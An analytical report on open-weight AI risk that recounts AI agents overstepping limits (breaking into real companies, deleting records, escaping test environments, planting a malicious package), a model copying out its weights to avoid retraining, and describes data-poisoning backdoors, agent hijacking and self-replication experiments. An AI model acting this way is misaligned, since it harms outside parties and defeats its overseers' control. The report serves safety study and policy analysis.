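Deep uncertainty means that people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities they would need to calculate an expected value. NTIA suggests several ways of dealing with it, including consulting widely, imagining different futures, searching for hidden problems and planning when to reconsider a decision. It also cites robust decision making, a method associated with RAND for finding choices that turn out acceptably under many assumptions.

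A developer can use the table above to see which combinations of p and H would make release a mistake, without having to guess either value. If hosting is worth 7 per period, a developer who releases the model is betting that there is less than a 1 percent chance of a harm of 607 units, or about 60 years of the model's benefits. People who can't agree on a probability may still be able to agree on whether that bet is reasonable, though the calculation doesn't settle that question.

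A different rule avoids probabilities by minimising the greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between what a choice brings and what the best choice would have brought. If no harm appears, hosting the model carries a regret of 6 units. If the harm does appear, releasing it brings 20 − H instead of the 7 from hosting, a regret of H − 13. The rule therefore favours hosting whenever H is above 19. But it gives the same answer whether the chance of harm is one in two or one in a billion. A developer could use it to reject almost any release by imagining a large enough harm, so it is a poor rule to use alone.

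Koh and Sanguanmoo analyse an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps how quickly a company may expand a technology and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The cap uses both learning by doing and learning by waiting. They prove that it gives society the best guaranteed result in their model, even if the company secretly knows more than the regulator or gains disproportionately from success. However, the regulator must still start with a probability that the technology is harmful and an estimate of the damage, so the proof doesn't solve the problem of unknown p and H.

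The most practical addition is a plan stating in advance what evidence would change the decision. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer changes a model's training, tools or method of release. A developer could also decide to extend hosting if users discover a serious ability that the developer's tests missed, and to publish the weights on a fixed date if they don't. Without such a date, the possibility of unknown harms could justify waiting forever, because hosting can never show that nothing is left to discover.

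## What harm can open models do when no user intends it?

Most of the harms described so far begin with someone who wants to cause them. But an AI agent can also damage other people's systems while carrying out a legitimate instruction, and a company can pass on a fault it doesn't know about. For each harm, we can ask whether publishing the weights makes it more likely or harder to repair, or whether a closed model would have caused it too. Some of the clearest cases, from 2026, involved closed models.

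### Agents that broke into real systems

Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret text on a practice machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped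 once it realised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

The testers wanted the models to attack practice machines, not real companies, so this was non-misuse harm. Anthropic blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet. It found no evidence that the models pursued their own goals or tried to hide what they did.

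OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger incident at the company in July, involving agents that were mostly copies of an unreleased research model. They were taking a very hard hacking test, in which OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for solutions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of them already had the answer they needed but misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

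Two of the models responsible had never been released in any form, so these incidents are evidence about capable agents in general rather than about openness. But public weights would have changed which safeguards were in place and what people could do afterwards.

Both companies had run the tests without the full safeguards their customers get. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. These protections are all outside the weights. People who download a model can add similar ones, but they have to know they need them, and many will run the model much as the testers did.

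Closed developers also have records to search. After finding the fourth incident in August, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It notified everyone affected. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said it did not know which model was behind the attack. Four days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents and quarantined the research model's weights. If a stranger had been running an open model on rented machines, Hugging Face might never have learned where the attack came from, and nobody could have quarantined every copy of the model.

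But having records didn't prevent the harm. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board in late May, weeks before the break-in. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it for seven months.

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But many useful agents need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by AISI in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

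OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Tse and colleagues, writing in November, left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Their description of the evidence is fair, since nobody has compared reckless behaviour in open and closed models in real use. But the lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because a lack of monitoring makes such behaviour harder to find as well as harder to stop. Publishing a model's weights probably means that more copies run without safeguards or monitoring, though it doesn't make the model itself more reckless.

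### Faults that nobody can recall

When Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower rate may not hold in real systems. Anthropic can move its customers to a better model by retiring the old one, but if Mythos 5 were open, people could keep using it for years.

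Altered versions make an open model even harder to correct. Suppose a developer publishes a faulty model, software firms fine-tune it for medical records, and hospitals install the results. To remove the fault, each firm must repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model, and each hospital must then replace its copy. If 80 percent of the firms update their versions and 80 percent of their customers install them, 64 percent of the hospitals get the correction. If the model passes through another layer of firms that updates at the same rate, the figure falls to 51 percent.

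Some users won't know that a warning about a model applies to them. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees compare such models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Engineers can find a radio on a tower, but nobody has a list of all the products that contain a particular model. The report is political and argues for American alternatives to Chinese models, but an American open model would pose the same problem.

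More faults may also come to light after release than before. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-release tests have become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This problem affects both open and closed models, but only developers of closed models can correct every copy when a test misses a fault.

Central control also carries risks. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached users because OpenAI changed the model behind its service. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would have kept the version it had tested, and its engineers could repair a fault without waiting for the developer. But openness clearly adds risk when a serious fault appears after thousands of people have copied a model, because many of them have no engineers and may never hear about the fault.

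### Flaws planted or inherited in training

Some faults enter a model through its training data, and someone may add them deliberately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that such data can seem harmless when tested alone but still create a backdoor when combined with clean data.

Researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training on the Michael lists alone did not have this effect.

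Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while keeping its coefficients small. We can see the idea with invented numbers. Let u be the coefficient for the task of continuing a list and v the coefficient for the name Michael. Suppose the task is three times as prominent as the name, so the model's tendency to speak German is 3u + v. In the Michael lists, the task and the name always occur together, so any coefficients that satisfy this equation fit the data:

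3u + v = 1

The solution with the smallest u² + v² is u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. The model has mostly linked German with number lists, so on an ordinary question the name alone produces a tendency of only 0.1. The clean lists contain the task without the name and come from a model that wasn't speaking German, so they require 3u = 0. Then u = 0 and v = 1, and the name alone produces the full effect.

The researchers found a similar but weaker effect with harmful behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on tasks, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Mixing these examples with clean ones raised the share of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, but didn't change it under a normal instruction. These are small models, and the effect was strong only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. Poisoned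 data also isn't always harmless by itself. In one run, another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, gave 74 percent of its answers in German after training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone.

The results matter for open models because different people often supply the data, fine-tune the model and deploy it. Each could check their own contribution and find nothing wrong. Casper and colleagues argue that a long chain of contributors creates more opportunities for one of them to add a backdoor. Closed developers face the same danger because they also train on data that other people wrote, but fewer people can alter their models.

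A planted flaw, or backdoor, is a borderline case of non-misuse harm because the person who planted it intended harm, but a hospital that installs the model does not. If that person later uses the backdoor to steal records, they are a malicious user and the theft is ordinary misuse. If a patient sets it off by accident, there is no malicious user. Trained refusals and account bans are meant to stop malicious users, so they do little about a flaw that an innocent user sets off. Instead, buyers have to check where the model and its data came from.

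Other flaws may come from careless training rather than sabotage. One is vulnerability to agent hijacking, in which an attacker other than the user hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. NIST says this can lead the agent to send out its user's private data or run malicious code.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports 2025 tests of three open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents using the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away their users' login details. The same model also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models, but that result involves users who intend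 harm.

This evaluation compared Chinese models with American ones, not open models with closed ones, and the American group included the open-weight gpt-oss. Later results also suggest that open models needn't be this weak. In July 2026, CAISI reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. Training newer models to resist hijacking doesn't protect the copies of DeepSeek's older models that people already have.

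The American government has also tested Chinese models for political slant. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

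CAISI's figures show an ideological slant, especially in Chinese. CNAS (2026), in an article calling for the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese developers, describes the findings as "deep ideological alignment" with the party, but "deep" is a strong word for 5 or 7 percent in English. The figures don't show whether the developers introduced the slant on purpose or it came from the training data.

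TechRepublic notes that CAISI ran the models locally, so the slant appears to be in the weights rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's service. A company that downloads the model therefore gets the slant, perhaps without knowing it. Open weights may spread a slant further, but they also let other people measure it and try to train it out. A closed model could be just as slanted, and its users would have less chance of correcting it.

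### Who is responsible?

Suppose a company asks its AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and hidden instructions in one message cause the assistant to send customer records to a stranger. The developer had done a poor job of training the model to resist hijacking. A volunteer then fine-tuned it to be more obedient and posted the new version online, and the company connected that version to its email without testing it. The attacker is most to blame but may be impossible to find. The developer never saw how people were using the model, the volunteer never promised that it was safe for email, and the company didn't know what the volunteer had changed.

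Casper and colleagues write that open models more often pass through many rounds of modification, often in several countries, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Unclear responsibility can also cause harm, because nobody tests the finished product if the developer, the volunteer and the company each expect someone else to do it. Testing the parts separately may not be enough, because in Clarke and colleagues' experiment the backdoor appeared only when they combined the two sets of data.

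Responsibility for closed models can be unclear too. In Anthropic's four incidents, Anthropic had trained the models, but its partner had built the tests, and the instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had re-run the models from various points in the transcripts, examined their internal workings, and concluded that they had behaved worse than it first thought. Anthropic needed weeks to separate the model's faults from the test's, even with complete records and a partner it knew.

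With an open model, an investigator may not be able to identify a volunteer who changed it, and the only records may belong to a company that has a reason to keep them private. Laws can give each party duties, but someone still has to find out who changed what.

The gap is much smaller when a company downloads a model directly from its developer, tests it and keeps its own logs. That company may be better able to explain a failure than the customer of a closed service, who can't examine the model or stop the provider from changing it. Openness therefore worsens this problem most when several parties have changed a model in turn and nobody has recorded the changes.

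### Inspection and shared failures

Outsiders can find faults in an open model without the developer's permission. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse access or adjust the model during the test. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best of its time.

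Closed developers can also allow outside investigations. Anthropic has given the research group METR wide access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents. But this access depends on Anthropic's agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks.

Kapoor and colleagues caution that public weights allow scrutiny but don't guarantee it. Even a careful inspection can miss a backdoor. Someone who tested the German-speaking model without mentioning Michael would have found nothing unusual. When inspectors do find a fault, the people running old copies still have to hear about it and act.

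Another argument for open models is that they reduce dependence on a few closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues compare this dependence with the Meltdown and Spectre security flaws, which put a huge number of computers at risk because they used similar processors. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of an AI failure in any month. On average there will be one failure a month, whether or not they share a model. If their models fail independently, the failures will usually come one or two at a time, and other hospitals can help. If they share one model that fails for everyone at once, most months will have no failures, but about once every eight years the AI will fail at all 100 hospitals together.

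When Hugging Face was breached, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. This kept stolen login details from leaving its systems, and staff examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This is only one case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it shows how several closed services can fail a user in the same way at the same time.

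Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to make models more varied, but Tse and colleagues point out that many products may still depend on a few open base models and inherit the same flaws. A hundred hospitals using different versions of GLM-5.2 could be almost as exposed to a shared flaw as a hundred using one closed model. The hospitals would be safer with models from several developers, whether open or closed.

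Much of the open-model world uses Hugging Face. After a break-in, the company found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the public models on its site. If they had altered a popular one, people could have downloaded a planted flaw from a source they trusted, and Hugging Face could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

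## Do open weights raise or lower existential risk?

Downloaded copies of a model cannot be recalled, which would matter most if the model could help cause an existential catastrophe. There are no past cases, so people argue from laboratory tests and assumptions about how AI will develop. They disagree about whether open weights make such a catastrophe more or less likely. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, puts the chance of an AI takeover near 30 percent, yet thinks publishing some fairly dangerous models may make humanity safer.

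### How open weights could raise the risk

A published model might turn out to be dangerous even if nobody wants to misuse it. In 2024, MIRI wrote that it expected some future models to be safe only under tight security, because an AI system might copy its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it (self-exfiltration). MIRI thought that models at the time probably couldn't do this. Large developers may eventually learn to prevent self-exfiltration, but once the weights are public, smaller and more careless groups will run the model too.

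The number of groups matters a great deal if one mistake is enough. Suppose each group that runs such a model has a 0.1 percent chance of losing control of it. If five companies run it, the chance that at least one of them loses control is about 0.5 percent. If 1,000 groups run it, the chance is 63 percent:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups fail independently. The result is the chance of a catastrophe only if one escaped model is enough to cause one. That is doubtful, because people would try to stop the model with the help of other AI systems.

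Open weights could also speed up AI research by giving more people good models to build on, which would leave less time for safety work. Greenblatt thinks this effect is probably harmful. He would also object to a release that revealed a major advance in training methods to competitors, though he notes that AI companies already leak a lot of information. More speculatively, he suggests that free models could slow progress by cutting the largest companies' profits and therefore their investment.

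The blogger Scott Alexander worries less about open weights than he once did. He opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone who obtained an advanced algorithm could become a leading lab. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he writes that people can use an open model but not improve on it. That is too strong, since researchers have made gpt-oss much better at particular problems for about $500 per problem. But few groups can afford to train the next generation of models.

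### Tests of self-replication

Autonomous replication means a model spreads working copies of itself without human control. In 2023, Seger and colleagues described this kind of ability as "more speculative" than help with weapons or hacking. Researchers have since run controlled tests of it.

Early tests of whether a model can replicate by itself measured the necessary skills separately. RepliBench, from UK AISI, includes tasks such as keeping control of a network of machines. A model probably has to be able to do all the tasks to replicate, but it might do them all and still fail to combine them.

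*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), a study from the non-profit Palisade Research, tested whether an AI agent could break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model's weights onto it and get the copy running. Open models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model.

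| Model acting as the agent | Type | Refused | Succeeded when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 19% | 33% |

The refusals provide little protection in an open model because people can fine-tune them away. The smaller Qwen model also did better than the larger one and needs only one powerful graphics chip.

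Copies could make further copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. This demonstration did not measure how often such chains succeed. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 percent for the second copy in a chain and 6 percent for the third, against different targets.

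A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one working copy, on average, before somebody deletes it. Each copy would need more than three attempts at a success rate of 33 percent, or about 17 at a rate of 6 percent. A successful attempt took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so a copy might have enough time to make that many attempts.

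Suitable targets would be much harder to find outside the laboratory. The test servers each had one simple flaw and none of the extra defences that real companies use, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding machines that are reachable, badly protected and powerful enough to run the model. The larger model's weights also fill about 119 gigabytes, and experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving so much data across a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

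Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next. It needs fewer powerful machines because it uses an open model that runs on a single graphics chip, and captured machines too weak to run the model can rely on copies of it running elsewhere in the network. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent.

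The worm also gained control of 23.1 machines on average. Guan and colleagues call this 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 percent. They seem to have divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm found.

Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws they exploit stops them. This one worked out its attacks as it spread, and it exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. No single machine controlled it, so shutting one down would not have stopped it. However, the researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and chose not to make the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary measures, such as dividing up a network and isolating infected machines, would still block its spread.

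Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months from being able to spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the only open model to complete the full copying cycle in Zhou and Freeman's test. It reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

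Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking. His objection has merit, because the simulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, and the devices had an entry point that required no login. Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success. But Kurtzer's objection doesn't apply to the Palisade experiment, in which open models broke into servers and left copies that could do the same.

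Household devices are also slow. The researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate. Even a model that matched GLM-5.2 in the simplified test could still fail against devices with passwords.

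### From copying to catastrophe

In all these tests, people told the models to replicate. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even as models' measured ability rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. But models have tried to copy themselves in more contrived experiments. In one, researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group.

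Future models might be more likely to spread without being told to. Developers increasingly train agents to pursue long-term goals, and an agent is more likely to achieve such a goal if nobody switches it off. But a person can also tell an open model to spread. Someone who releases a worm that runs on an open model to steal money may be unable to stop it, so misuse could turn into a loss of control.

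Open weights make replication easier because anyone, including an AI agent, can download them, whereas a closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without prompting instead of copying them from the first machine. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. A closed model that escaped its developer's control could therefore use a weaker open model to spread, even if it couldn't take its own weights with it.

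Software can spread widely without gaining the power to take over. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted British hospitals, but it didn't threaten humanity's survival. The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that open models could go rogue and spread across the internet, but expects them to gain little power that way. He worries more about AI systems inside influential institutions taking power.

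The test on television boxes fits Ngo's view, since a model that takes 43 minutes to give a short answer is unlikely to take over the world. An AI system that manages a bank's payments or a ministry's correspondence already has access that a rogue copy would have to steal. Ngo's argument would be weaker if rogue copies could earn money, hire people or capture large amounts of computing power. The worm captured some computing power, but only on a small laboratory network. None of the tests measured whether copies could use their numbers to gain lasting influence.

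### How open weights could lower the risk

Safety researchers outside AI companies depend heavily on open models, which they can examine and alter freely. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) says it is hard to overstate how useful open models are for this research, but he also urges safety researchers to do more about the models' risks. Even MIRI considers this usefulness an important reason to make current models more open.

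Much of this benefit exists because closed developers restrict access. Greenblatt writes that open weights would be substantially less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Seger and colleagues recommend giving vetted researchers and auditors such access instead of publishing the weights. But a company can withdraw that access, and it may be reluctant to help researchers who want to show that its product is dangerous.

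Open models may also make people more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt expects wider awareness to reduce the risks of AI takeover and of a small group using AI to seize power. This is plausible, because governments find it harder to ignore abilities that anyone can try. But nobody has measured the effect, and closed services such as ChatGPT have also introduced huge numbers of people to AI.

Concentrated power could itself cause an existential catastrophe by producing a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, whoever controlled the best systems would need far fewer people to cooperate. Alexander describes the choice as between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". He thinks staying free without open weights would be possible but harder.

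Open weights would not make everyone equal, because people also need computers to run the models. A company that could run a million copies of a model would still have 10,000 times as many as a group of citizens that could run a hundred. Dictators can also download open models, and MIRI warns that open training data and code could help oppressive governments and foreign militaries build more capable systems of their own.

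Seger and colleagues would spread control in other ways, such as democratic oversight and wider participation in decisions about AI. These could give citizens a say in how companies use their best models, which open weights don't do. But they work only if companies and governments agree to share power and keep sharing it. People can run a downloaded model without anyone's permission, so the case for open weights is stronger where people have good reason to distrust both companies and governments.

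### Greenblatt's net-benefit argument

Greenblatt weighs these benefits against the roughly 100,000 deaths a year he expects from open models that can help amateurs make biological weapons. He also expects AI takeover and other causes to kill about 20 percent of humanity, averaged over possible outcomes. Because that toll is so much larger, even a slight reduction in takeover risk could outweigh the deaths from biological weapons.

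A very small reduction in existential risk could offset the deaths that open models cause. Expected fatalities of 20 percent, in a world population of 8.2 billion, amount to about 1.6 billion people. If open models caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years, the total would be 500,000. They would prevent about that many expected deaths by lowering expected fatalities from 20 percent to 19.994 percent.

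For someone less worried about takeover, open models would have to reduce the risk by a much larger percentage. If expected deaths from takeover were only 0.1 percent of the world's population, or 8.2 million people, open models would have to reduce them by about 6 percent to save the same 500,000 lives. Greenblatt says the benefits of open models would probably not outweigh the harms if he trusted companies and governments to handle future risks well.

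However, if open models raised expected fatalities from 20 percent to 20.006 percent, the expected death toll would rise by 500,000, on top of the deaths from terrorism. Nobody can measure such small changes, so the argument depends on whether open models lower takeover risk at all. Greenblatt thinks they probably do, but says he hasn't fully justified this. He therefore doesn't campaign for such releases, and he would regard a company that made one on its own authority as acting aggressively.

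He expects the balance to change as models improve. He thinks open weights will probably become harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress (finding methods that get better results from the same computing power) by about 1.5 times, or once they can replicate and adapt autonomously. If researchers largely solved AI misalignment, he might support releasing even highly capable models.

It is hard to tell how close models are to the 1.5 threshold. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites a report that Claude writes 70 to 90 percent of the code Anthropic uses to develop future models. Research may have sped up much less than that share suggests, because coding is only part of the work. If researchers spent a fifth of their time writing code and AI reduced that time to nothing, their work would go 1.25 times as fast. To reach 1.5 times, coding would have to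 have taken up at least a third of their time. The report is also about a closed model, and open ones would probably reach the threshold some months later.

Open models seem closer to the replication threshold. They can already copy themselves between weak servers, although nobody has shown that they can find their own targets and survive on the open internet. Greenblatt now seems to have been optimistic when he guessed in 2025 that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models with such abilities. By the time Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2 could complete their simplified replication test, Z.ai had already published the weights of a more capable successor.

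### Does a six-month lead help?

Alexander argues that the takeover threat from open models is limited because closed ones are about six months ahead. Suppose the closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people want, but an open model of the same ability would be dangerous. The closed models would have six months to warn people and help them prepare. He expects the balance between attack and defence to favour humanity even after the open model appears.

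Alexander's six months is near the top of recent estimates, which mostly run from three to seven months. Alexander also says the lead has stayed about the same for several years. But it used to be longer. In 2024, MIRI compared GPT-3.5 with an open model of similar ability that came out 21 months later. If the lead is now three months, defenders have half as long as Alexander assumes.

Whether a three-month lead for closed models is enough depends on the threat. Early access to Claude Mythos Preview helped defenders find software flaws, but a few months would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. If AI progress accelerates, the same lead might mean a larger gap in ability than it does today, which would help aligned closed models protect people. But governments and hospitals would still need time to act on those models' output.

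The argument also assumes that the closed models are aligned, and Alexander says that nobody knows how to align AI. The models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 showed no sign of trying to take over, but their developers could not rely on them. If the leading closed models are dangerously misaligned, they will probably threaten humanity before open models can, so a ban on open weights would do little good.

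Closed models could also be somewhat misaligned but safe enough while their developers monitor and restrict them. An equally capable open model might have the same faults and would lack those protections, and people couldn't fully trust the closed models to help them prepare. MIRI's argument for caution is much more convincing in this case than if closed models were either fully aligned or beyond anyone's control.

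Ngo would like open models to stay a year or two behind closed ones. He wrote that they already did, so he expected closed models to matter more. By the recent estimates, the lag is now much shorter than he wanted. If open models seemed likely to catch up, he would require developers to wait for a fixed period before publishing weights, so that other people could first use the model to strengthen their defences.

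### Acting before or after a warning

Alexander stays neutral about open weights partly because he thinks governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly after them. He would therefore save political effort for threats where reacting after the first disaster would be too late. He puts takeover by a superintelligent AI in that group, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He expects hacking and biological terrorism to give some warning, since AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.

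He admits that AI might improve so quickly that no attack happens in between. Open weights add another difficulty because, after a first disaster, a government can forbid new releases but can't remove the models people have already downloaded. If the government took a year to act, the downloaded models could include some much more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm.

MIRI wants to establish a precedent before dangerous models exist, and to allow releases only when developers can be confident that a release won't cause significant harm. Seger and colleagues are less restrictive. They think open release has done more good than harm so far, but that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. With ordinary software, openness helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find and repair flaws. Seger and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink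 with AI models, whose flaws take longer to study and are harder to repair.

Greenblatt is not persuaded that setting a precedent is politically worthwhile, because people would have to fight popular releases that they didn't think were especially harmful in return for a doubtful advantage later. His alternative relies on somebody noticing when models reach his thresholds, but models could cross them between one release and the next. In the Palisade tests, Claude's success rate rose from 16 to 81 percent between two versions released three months apart.

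## Why does a test built on present misuse miss later harms?

A developer could follow Kapoor and colleagues' six steps before every release and still publish a model that later contributes to a disaster. The steps work well for known kinds of misuse, such as fake sexual images, but less well for harms that have never happened.

### What the six steps leave out

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so their method excludes accidents. They also leave out AI takeover and, as they acknowledge, unknown risks. Of the five categories of harm, their method covers only near-term misuse and foreseeable future misuse.

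Even for those two, the method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits or to count what people lose if the developer withholds the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that other approaches will be needed. A company or government would be wrong to read "no evidence of marginal risk" as "safe to release".

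The analyst first names a threat, and every later step of the test depends on that choice. Kapoor and colleagues took their seven threats from existing research, and all seven involve a person who wants to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for test answers, without anyone intending harm. An analyst working through the seven threats would not have considered such a case.

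An analyst can adapt the method to accidents by describing a failure instead of an attacker, much as an engineer asks what happens if a valve sticks. But this doesn't work for harms that nobody can describe, so a finding of no marginal risk doesn't cover them.

### Evidence that arrives after the release

The US government faced this problem when it considered restricting open models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. But it acknowledged that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Evidence that arrives after an open model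 is released can improve only later releases.

Good experiments also take time. The laboratory study of 153 beginners tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind closed ones. Open models had therefore probably caught up with the tested ones before the study was published. If it had found that models helped beginners a great deal, the warning would have come too late to keep that ability out of open models.

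NTIA's concession applies to closed models as well as open ones. This is slightly reassuring, because a dangerous ability will often appear in a closed model first. But open models have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months, which is the time available to design a study, run it, publish it and act on it.

Some evidence never becomes public. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about their agents' break-ins in 2026. However, Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice may have little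 evidence to disclose even if it wants to.

### Rare disasters and short records

Suppose open models create a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. This is close to the figure Ryan Greenblatt gave for the added risk of a pandemic from models that can help amateurs. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be:

0.999³ ≈ 0.997

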